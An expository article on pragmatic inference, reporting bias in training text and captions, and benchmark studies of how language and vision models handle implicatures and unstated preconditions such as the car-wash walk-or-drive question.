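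These studies are about "some" and "all". Merrill Garrett and Robert Harnish looked at stereotypes instead, in work they discuss in *Q-phenomena, I-phenomena and impliciture*. They compared Levinson's second heuristic, which draws on general knowledge of the world, with Bach's idea that long use has attached some unspoken content to particular forms of words. For example, "I've had breakfast" normally means this morning. Their evidence favoured Bach's idea. Dorjee, Garrett and Harnish add in *Mandatory processing of implied content* that people process novel expressions differently from established ones. Some inferences that seem to draw on knowledge of the world may therefore depend on knowing how people talk.

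The line between saying and implicating is also less clear to ordinary people than to theorists. Raymond Gibbs and Jessica Moise reported in 1997 that people recognize the line, and that they count some of the content that listeners fill in as said. Nicolle and Clark tried to repeat the work in *Experimental pragmatics and what is said* and found that people sometimes chose an outright implicature as the best paraphrase of what the speaker had said.

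None of this rules out Levinson's account or Sperber and Wilson's, but it makes it unlikely that one mechanism fills every gap. For a reader of prompts, it is more useful to ask how much a speaker's silence should change what the reader believes, and there are mathematical models of this.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's reasoning into a model with three imaginary people, each reasoning about the one before. The version here includes a penalty for each sentence, as in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022).

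The literal listener, *L*₀, hears a sentence *u*, discards every situation *s* in which it would be false, and otherwise keeps his prior beliefs:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\, P(s).$$

Here *u*(*s*) is 1 if the sentence is true in that situation and 0 if it is not. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The speaker, *S*₁, knows the situation and prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to it, minus a cost *C* for the effort of saying them:

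$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha \log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)\big).$$

The number α is the speaker's rationality. At 0 she ignores how well a sentence informs the listener, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the most informative one. Finally, the pragmatic listener, *L*₁, asks which situation would have made this speaker choose this sentence:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\, P(s).$$

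Suppose that families in some town eat 90% of their dinners with forks and 10% with their fingers. The plain phrase "a family eating dinner" describes both kinds of dinner and has a penalty of 0. The marked phrase "a family eating dinner with their fingers" describes only the second kind and has a penalty of 1. The speaker's rationality parameter is 1.

A literal listener who hears the plain sentence still gives forks 90% and fingers 10%. If he hears the marked sentence, he is certain of fingers. A speaker who has forks in mind can only use the plain sentence, because the other would be false. One who has fingers in mind can use either. The plain sentence scores 0.1 for her and the marked one scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so she uses the plain one with probability

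$$S_1(\text{plain} \mid \text{fingers}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.368} \approx 0.214.$$

The pragmatic listener combines this with the prior:

$$L_1(\text{fingers} \mid \text{plain}) = \frac{0.214 \times 0.1}{0.214 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.023.$$

Hearing the plain sentence lowers the listener's probability of fingers from 10% to about 2.3%. The default becomes more likely because the speaker said nothing about cutlery.

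How much stronger the inference becomes depends on how easily she could have spoken up. If the marked sentence took no extra effort, the 2.3% would fall to 1%. If the effort were set at 3, the figure would be nearly 7%, because a speaker might well not bother. A reader can therefore infer more from silence about cutlery, which takes three words to mention, than from silence about unusual lighting, which the requester would struggle to describe. The model also assumes that the speaker has a particular dinner in mind. Someone who has not thought about cutlery would type the same four words, and the reader could infer nothing about it from her silence.

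Grice's problem with alternatives also remains. Someone still has to decide which sentences the speaker could have used, and here there were only two.

### Stating the obvious

If leaving a default unsaid strengthens it, stating it might weaken it. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) tested this in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* with 24 short stories about routine activities. In one, John, who often shops at the grocery store round the corner, comes home with his shopping and chats to his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells another roommate, Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!"

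Participants rated how often John usually pays, on a scale from "never" (0) to "always" (100). Other participants gave their ratings without seeing Susan's remark. The three experiments had 700 people each and differed only in how the speaker introduced the obvious fact. The ratings below are averages over all the stories.

| Wording | Without the remark | With the remark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
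| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | −13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | −10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | −5.3 |

So people who read that John had paid thought him less likely to be someone who usually pays. The exclamation mark alone does not explain this, because "He got some apples!" did not lower the ratings for apples, and "Oh yeah, and" lowered ratings about as much without expressing surprise. The drop did not appear when the story began by explaining that John is typically broke and doesn't usually pay, which made the remark that he had paid news.

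The more habitual an activity already was, the more its ratings tended to fall when somebody mentioned it. This graded effect fits a weighing of probabilities better than an all-or-nothing default. The averages don't show whether most readers became slightly doubtful or a few decided that John was a shoplifter. Ratings also don't show what readers were thinking, and some may have concluded only that Susan talks oddly. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances*, by Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg, addressed this by asking readers to state their inferences, and confirmed that people do infer that the mentioned activity is less habitual.

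Reading times support the same conclusion. Kravtchenko and Demberg describe an experiment from 2021 in which people read about a cousin, Mary, who never does things as expected. After that introduction, they took less time to read that she chopped carrots with a shovel than that she used a knife. In *This better be interesting*, Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) argue that listeners expect something informative simply because a speaker has decided to speak.

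The basic Rational Speech Act model cannot reproduce what people infer about John's habits from "He paid the cashier." The sentence is true whether he pays every week or once a year, so the model's listener learns only that he paid this time. To infer anything about his habits, the listener has to be able to doubt its own background knowledge.

### Marbles that don't sink

Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) had already built such a listener in *Wonky worlds* for a different puzzle. Someone throws 15 marbles into a pool, and a witness reports that some of the marbles sank. Most people would expect all 15 to sink. In the basic model, a literal listener who hears "some" would already guess that all of them did, so "some" is almost as informative as "all". The pragmatic listener should therefore still believe that all 15 sank.

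Degen and colleagues first asked 60 people how many objects, such as marbles, they expected to sink, break, stick to a wall and so on, in 90 cases. Two further groups of 120 read what a witness had said about the same cases and judged what had happened. One group estimated a number and the other rated the chances of none, some or all. When the witness said "some", most people thought it unlikely that all the marbles had sunk. Prior expectations hardly affected the estimates, which rose by only 0.18 for each extra object that the first group had expected to be affected. When the witness said something uninformative, such as "What a stupid thing to do," people's answers followed the expectations closely, which shows that they still knew how marbles behave.

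The proposed explanation is that listeners decide the world in question is "wonky", perhaps because the marbles are hollow plastic. In the extended model, the listener considers two possibilities: either the usual expectations hold, or something is odd and every number from 0 to 15 is equally likely. If the remark makes little sense in a normal world, the second possibility becomes more likely. Adding this possibility cut the model's average squared error for the number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15. A last group of 60 people rated whether the objects were normal, and their ratings followed the pattern the model predicted. "Some of them sank" made objects seem odd both when people had expected almost none to sink and when they had expected almost all to.

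The fit calls for some caution because it is best when the listener starts out thinking that the world is as likely to be odd as not. That may be true of people answering strange questions online, but it can hardly be true of people in ordinary conversation. It is also unclear whether the participants doubted the marbles, the witness or the witness's use of the word "some". *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, compares models in which the listener doubts the speaker's rationality, the shared background or both.

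Kravtchenko and Demberg adapted the idea to John by letting the listener reason about his habits as well as about this one trip. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that 90% of shoppers pay on nine trips out of ten, and the other 10% pay on only half their trips. Susan chooses her words as if Peter knew which kind of shopper John is. Give her a rationality of 7 and the extra sentence a cost of 3, which are the values that Kravtchenko and Demberg used. If John is a regular payer, she will bother to mention that he paid about 9% of the time. If he is an unreliable one, she will mention it about 86% of the time. Peter can then work backwards. Before she spoke, the chance that John was unreliable was 10%. Now it is

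$$\frac{0.864 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.864 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.094 \times 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.36.$$

If Peter had been in the shop and seen John pay, the chance that John doesn't usually pay would have fallen to about 6%, because reliable people pay. Hearing it from Susan raises that chance instead, by an amount that depends on how carefully she chooses her words. With a rationality of 1, her remark leaves the chance at roughly 10%.

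Even this model can't explain why an exclamation mark, which doesn't change the meaning of the sentence, makes the inference stronger. Kravtchenko and Demberg add the assumption that listeners may miss or forget a flat remark and are less likely to miss an emphatic one. Listeners can then infer that a speaker who adds emphasis wants the remark to be noticed. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose the probabilities of forgetting by hand, so the match with the data shows only that the explanation could work.

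### When a prompt states the obvious

These results predict that spelling out a default can mislead a cooperative reader. Suppose a human illustrator is asked to draw "a family eating dinner, each of them with two arms". Without the last six words, she would have drawn the arms without thinking about it. Now she has to wonder why anyone would mention them. Perhaps the story is about a family of surgical patients, or the arms are supposed to be the focus of the picture. She may well draw two arms on each person and still get the picture wrong, for example by having everyone hold up their hands.

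A plain mention of something obvious should do less harm than an emphatic one. In the cashier experiments, the plain sentence moved the ratings by about 5 points and the marked ones by 11 to 13, so a requester who writes "IMPORTANT: TWO ARMS" probably makes things worse. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were judging a stranger's habits and were not asked to draw anything. A reader may also attribute the remark to the requester's caution, especially if it appears in a long list of equally obvious ones.

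The requester can avoid the problem by giving her reason. If she writes, "The last version had a hand missing, so please check the arms," the illustrator can see why she mentioned something obvious, just as the participants could once they had read the story about John being broke. An image model may not follow that explanation. If the captions it learned from mention people's arms mainly when the arms are remarkable, a prompt specifying two ordinary arms will resemble the captions of pictures with unusual arms.

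## What models can learn about the obvious

Generative models learn largely from texts and captions, in which people leave out the obvious just as they do in requests. This tendency to mention the unusual and omit the obvious is called reporting bias. A program that estimated how often something is true from how often it is stated would overestimate how common unusual things are relative to ordinary ones.

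### Murder and breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million, or still only 1.9 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

Body parts vary just as much in how often they are mentioned, though nearly everyone has all of them. Phrases such as "my head" or "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, compared with 18.5 million for eyes, 6.3 million for arms, 47,000 for the spleen and 17,000 for the gallbladder.

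Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by Grice's maxim of quantity and partly by people's wish to be interesting. Because of the second motive, some common things still get into print. People like to describe each other's hair, so "brown hair" outnumbers "red hair" by 595,000 to 383,000, but red hair is much rarer in life than those figures suggest.

The bias misled programs that collected facts from text, and even programs whose facts were entered by hand. Lenat recalled that Cyc, one of the hand-built programs, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its entries for that period covered only famous people.

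A language model can combine hints from many sentences rather than just count phrases. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) repeated the comparison with three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models gave some probability to every action on the list, including those the phrase counts had missed, and came closer than the counts to the true frequency of blinking and eating. But they exaggerated dying even more than the text did, and overall their estimates were further from real life than the raw counts were. BERT's most likely verb after "The person is" was "killed". A version of GPT-2 was given a story in which a man turned on the faucet, and in one of its continuations his blood sprayed everywhere.

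In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme tested models of the same period with fill-in-the-blank prompts based on people's answers in a psychological study. Shwartz and Choi describe the results as reasonably good, but better for facts such as "a bear is an animal" than for how things look, which people write about less.

These models are now obsolete, so we can't infer from them what a current model has learned about breathing. An image model also learns from pictures, which should help it learn how things look, but it still depends on captions to connect the pictures with words.

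### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, predicted from Grice's maxims that image captions would omit the relative positions and number of objects, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen after. People write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog", because the longer version gives one animal undue importance and leaves unclear whose left is meant. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under the same picture without a special reason.

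Kamath and colleagues checked this in four collections of pictures and text. LAION-2B consists of about two billion pictures from the web with their original descriptions. COCO has captions by paid annotators. The other two are the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which are vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. A program searched for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Some matches were false, such as "under" in "jeans under $25", which has nothing to do with position. The researchers therefore inspected 100 matches of each kind in each collection and scaled down the totals. This gave the following estimates of how many entries really contain each kind of information.

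| Collection | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Although 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, the word "black" appears in far more, 3.2% of the dataset. "Black" is also easier to learn than "before", because black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, while scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

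To find out whether the gaps matter, Kamath and colleagues gave models a picture and asked them to choose the right caption or, for some models, to state a number. Human experts got everything right. The simplest models were versions of OpenCLIP, which scores how well a caption matches a picture and was trained on LAION. The smallest got 31% on position and 59% on time, where guessing would get 25% and 50%. On negation it got only 12%, compared with 25% for guessing. It ignored the word "not", so it tended to choose one of the three captions that denied something true of the object instead of the one that denied something false. This is a concern for image generation too, since several text-to-image models have used a CLIP text encoder to read prompts.

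Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, larger models and more data improved only counting. The models got no better at handling position and time, and their error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. By extrapolation, even counting would need several orders of magnitude more computing to reach human accuracy.

Adding captions translated from other languages made the small model worse at everything except negation, and its counting score fell from 43% to 23%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. That is plausible, but one small model's scores are indirect evidence for it, and the translation itself could have damaged the captions.

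The paper's title overstates its results for other kinds of model. Enlarging LLaVA-1.5 from 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised its score on position from 38% to 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 98.5% on position, and OpenAI's o1 reached 97% on time. Negation remained hard, and the best score was o1's 65%. These closed models date from 2024, and their makers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better captions explain the higher scores. The evidence that scale doesn't fix these failures is good for OpenCLIP but weak for more recent models.

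People include more of the missing information when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 COCO pictures under different instructions. Replacing COCO's own instructions with ones that asked for four kinds of information raised the share of captions that mentioned position from 8% to 14%, a count from 23% to 39%, an absence from 2% to 52% and time from 2% to 44%. Instructions that asked only for counts and positions had almost no effect on mentions of time. Longer captions did not solve the problem either. A further 50 captions, each at least 50 words long, contained no negation or mention of time.

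It is less certain whether such captions would produce a better model. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough of them, so they mixed existing counting questions into 26,000 training examples until 39% involved counting. Further training on this mixture raised LLaVA-1.5's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. Even with the extra counting data, the model was still far less accurate than people.

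### What works against the bias

A photograph shows whatever is in front of the camera, so it can help a model learn what the caption omits. Although "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", Kamath and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which vision-language models did well on colours. An image generator should benefit even more, because its training makes it reproduce the whole picture, including hands. The caption tests don't measure this, because they involve models that read pictures rather than make them. Pictures also have their own bias, because people choose what to photograph. In the COCO sample, few images showed more than two of the same object.

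Long texts often imply facts that nobody would state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" would be odd to write if dropped glasses didn't usually break. The early models' estimates for blinking and eating suggest that they learned from such hints. But when Shwartz and Choi deliberately added sentences like "but it didn't break" to a test of cause and effect, most models' scores fell, partly because the models handled negation badly.

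There is also a limit to what any amount of text can teach. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, consider a listener who receives only a speaker's words, *U*, and has to work out the meaning, *M*, without the context, *C*. The uncertainty that remains has two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The first part would remain even if the listener knew the context. The second is what the context would have settled. If there are |*M*| possible meanings, the chance *p* of picking the right one cannot exceed

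$$1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|M| - 1)},$$

where *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Suppose "a family eating dinner" leaves forks, chopsticks and fingers equally likely, and knowing the city would settle the matter. The uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, all of it in the second part, and the formula gives *p* = 1/3. A model that sees only those four words can't beat a blind guess, however much it has read.

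This limit applies to features that vary with the situation. It doesn't prevent a model from learning that diners have hands attached to their arms, because that is almost certain with or without the context.

Synthetic captions, which a model writes instead of a person, could state the obvious as often as developers want. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, under instructions that asked for counts and positions. The keywords were more common than in COCO, but the hand check found a smaller share of genuine counting (6.0% against 10.4%). Many of the descriptions were wrong, with "left" for "right" or a miscounted group. Synthetic captions therefore help only if somebody asks for the missing information and the model writing them can see it. A current model would presumably make fewer such mistakes but would still need the instruction.

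Preference training might also counter the bias by rewarding answers that fit what people meant. Cheng and Cotterell note that it supplies a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks. The earlier results on omitted prompt requirements suggest that it builds in some popular defaults. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists preference training among the predictors of skill at inferring what speakers mean.

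However, preference training has an inconsistent effect on at least one inference. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. They tested successive versions of the same open models, which had to answer without reasoning first. In Tülu 3, preference training cut the share of "yes" answers from 46% to 14%. In OLMo 3, preference training raised the share from 40% to 54%, and later training lowered it to 32%.

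### Tests of implicature

Of these tests, *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, by Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed comparison with people. It has 271 short exchanges, each with an implicature and a later remark that cancels it. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," implying that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

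Ninety people rated how likely the suggested conclusion was, some with the cancelling remark and some without it. The models answered "true" or "false". They included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The table gives the share of implicatures recognized before any cancellation.

| Type of implicature | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
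| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Implied causes in news articles | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented conversations | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" may not show that models can infer what a remark implies. Two models also scored 100% when they were given only the implied conclusion, such as "Not all places nail them for tax", without the remark itself. They could have been relying on prior assumptions about the world.

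The telephone conversations are the hardest and most lifelike part. In one, a speaker mentions living close to the golf course, which suggests that he and his family play there. He later cancels that implicature by complaining that the house is taking up all their time. People both recognized the implicature and lowered their ratings after it was cancelled in 72% of these conversations. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did both in 40%. GPT-5.4 did both in 32%, though it kept its answer in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant.

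GPT-5.4's low score may be partly an artefact of the measurement. A success required the probability of "true" to fall, but Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated that probability from only ten answers for OpenAI's models, so a small drop could easily go undetected. They could read the open models' probabilities directly, so this doesn't explain Qwen's result. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found a similar tendency not to revise in longer tasks. Average scores fell from 90% to 65% when models received instructions piece by piece, partly because they stuck to their early assumptions.

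In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" may be a plain question, but when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open window, it is probably a request to close the window. Models had to choose among five interpretations. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. One typical mistake was reading hostility into a question. When a younger sibling was struggling with the groceries and an older one asked, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people took it as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as a jibe about weakness.

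The gap of about 20 points probably overstates the difference between models and people, because Arai and Ren selected the items in two ways that favour people. They chose many of them because models and annotators disagreed about them, and they kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed with each other. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

More capable models tend to interpret language more as people do. *Implicature in Interaction*, a 2025 comparison of five models, reports that GPT-4o tracked human interpretations well and smaller models did worse. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Kou and colleagues varied only how much reasoning models wrote out before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning made the interpretation of "some" or "or" more literal. Qwen3-32B became 51 percentage points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all", and GPT-5 became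 21 points less likely. Reasoning did often improve the interpretation of indirect answers, where context matters more.

There were exceptions. DeepSeek-V4 moved towards "not all", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved in opposite directions depending on the question format. Kou and colleagues did not test people. A literal reading of "some" is not a logical error, but it would be unhelpful to someone who reports that some of the tests failed and gets a reply that treats it as possible that they all failed.

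On this evidence, models from 2025 and early 2026 match people on textbook implicatures but do worse than people in realistic conversation. None of the comparisons with people here includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still do worse.

### Having knowledge and using it

Here, a model has a piece of knowledge if it gives the right answer when asked for it. It uses that knowledge unprompted if its output is consistent with the fact even when the request doesn't mention it. A model can have knowledge without using it unprompted. For example, it may answer correctly that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, and still advise someone who wants to wash the car to walk there.

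A model can state an obvious fact more easily when a question identifies it, as when someone asks how many hands a person has. A request for a picture of a family dinner doesn't mention hands, gravity or the position of mouths, so the model has to account for them without being prompted. Linguists make a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to models by comparing the probabilities they assign to sentences with their answers to explicit questions about meaning.

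The reasoning experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can reach an expected interpretation and then not act on it. Kou and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B at various points in its reasoning and made it answer at once. It took "some" to mean "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% by the end. In two thirds of the individual runs, the model would have given the expected answer at some earlier point but finished with the literal one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model was unable to produce the expected interpretation. It doesn't prove that the model "had" that interpretation in mind, because an interruption might itself change the answer.

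*DRInQ* offers a weaker example. GPT-4o wrote the test's situations, each designed to give a question a particular hidden meaning, yet it scored only 62% on the difficult items when it had to pick that meaning from a list. Arai and Ren conclude that writing such scenes is easier for models than interpreting them. But people disagreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning on many of the difficult items, so some of its wrong answers may reflect badly written situations rather than a failure to use what it knew.

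A cleaner test would check each fact twice, once with a direct question and once with a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly but uses only 60 of those 95 facts correctly in the tasks. More training text about the other 35 would do little to help. The model would need to get better at identifying when a task depends on them.

Noticing what a request leaves unsaid is difficult because most of what a model knows is irrelevant to any given request. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a program that learns only that John is a person. It could infer with certainty that he has skin cells, but the less certain inferences that he has a job and lives somewhere are much more likely to matter. They suggest that reporting bias could help, since what people write about is a rough guide to what is worth inferring. But it is a poor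 guide to hidden constraints, because people seldom mention them until something has gone wrong.

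## Hidden preconditions in practical questions

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though he needed to have the car with him to wash it there. The post spread widely. The models overlooked a condition that the plan needed to work, which makes the mistake closer to the qualification problem than to the frame problem, the comparison many commentators made.

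Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, then asked 53 of them the question, requiring each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) reports that eleven chose "drive" on the first run. Over ten further runs, only five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), while 33 were never right. Models that answered wrongly mostly gave as their reasons that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

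Some right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first run, on the grounds that growing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Its next ten answers gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Opper also tested people through Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback. Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. The 71.5% figure comes from two vendors, with no account of who the participants were, and Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think. Some may hardly have read the question. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that everybody gets this right.

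### Distance against the car

A model that says "drive" may have thought about where the car needs to be, or it may just like driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for the difference in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made each model answer at once, without writing any reasoning, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

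$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking. The test varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps, and did the same for a coffee shop, which people can sensibly walk to if it is close. If a model accounted for the precondition, the distance to the car wash would not matter, and the model's score would stay below zero at every step.

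No model behaved like that. In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97), but it was lower by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car counted as one consideration among others, and a short enough distance could outweigh it.

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. A score of 4.9 means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking, and the model didn't switch to driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash, or about 8 to 1 in favour of driving. Changing the destination from coffee to the car wash lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score slightly less (3.0 points against 3.5), but that model only weakly favoured walking to the coffee shop, so the smaller drop was enough to switch its answer to driving.

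GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to get the original question right, but it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason. The other six switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so they would have seemed competent if the question had been about a more distant car wash.

The constraint is sometimes stronger. Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of the six models in that test rejected the shop at every price.

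### Which preconditions models miss

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a set of 500 prompts called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Most combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of unstated precondition. They ran 14 models ten times on each prompt. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 90% of the time. The table gives average accuracy on the 142 basic prompts in which the precondition applies.

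| Kind of precondition | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest kind of precondition for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got 29% of those prompts right and GPT-5.4 got 61%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91%. As in the distance experiment, models did better when the cue was weaker. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

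Reporting bias may be part of the reason. People complain in writing about flat tyres and closed shops, but they have little reason to mention that they took their car to the car wash. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

HOB also includes versions of the prompts without the precondition, and accuracy fell to 74% on those. That could mean some models choose the more cautious option whether or not they need to. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals in much more than the precondition (their lengths differed by ten words on average), so the drop could have other causes.

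### Taking the precondition away

A model that always answers "drive" would answer the car wash question correctly, along with every other question whose right answer is "drive". A question about someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card would reveal this flaw, because that person might as well walk.

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of this kind. In each pair, a small edit removes the precondition but leaves the goal, the question and the two options unchanged. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw both versions of the same scenario. A pair went into the benchmark only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. The researchers fixed the items before running any model on them. In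 July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times.

Let *p*_A be how often a model picks the cautious option when the precondition is active, and *p*_R how often it picks that option when the edit has removed it. Missing a precondition that applies is under-activation, with a rate of 1 − *p*_A. Acting on one that doesn't apply is over-activation, with a rate of *p*_R. Selectivity is the difference that the precondition makes:

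$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

Averaging the accuracy on the two halves of the benchmark gives balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}.$$

GPT-5.4 picked the cautious option 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% of the time when it wasn't. Its selectivity was therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy (1 + 0.61)/2, or about 0.81. For the human raters the figures were 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86 and 0.93. The table adds some other models and an imaginary one that always picks the cautious option. (Small discrepancies are due to rounding.)

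| | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A benchmark that only asks questions with an active precondition measures only the first column, where the imaginary model ties with Claude Opus 4.6 for first place. The first column exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between over-activation and under-activation, so it overstates the performance of any model that errs toward caution more often than away from it. All ten models did, GPT-5.4 by the most (11 points). Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a precondition, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually picked the cautious option for both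 questions, and it dropped to fourth once the questions without an active precondition were counted too.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the pairs were selected using the same ratings.

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Driving to pick up a lamp wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. A developer might reasonably accept some over-activation for fewer missed preconditions, but would need both error rates to decide.

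The ten models again did worst on presence questions, choosing the cautious option in an average of 73% of those that required it, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose it in only 47%, and almost all the preconditions it missed involved presence. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Over-activation varied less, from 19% to 28% across the five kinds.

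Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers with a note describing the precondition, and gave it the same note for questions edited to remove that precondition. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. Without the note, it graded everything correctly.

### Prompts that are meant to help

If the model knows that the car has to be there, a better prompt might make it use that knowledge. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and ran each version 20 times.

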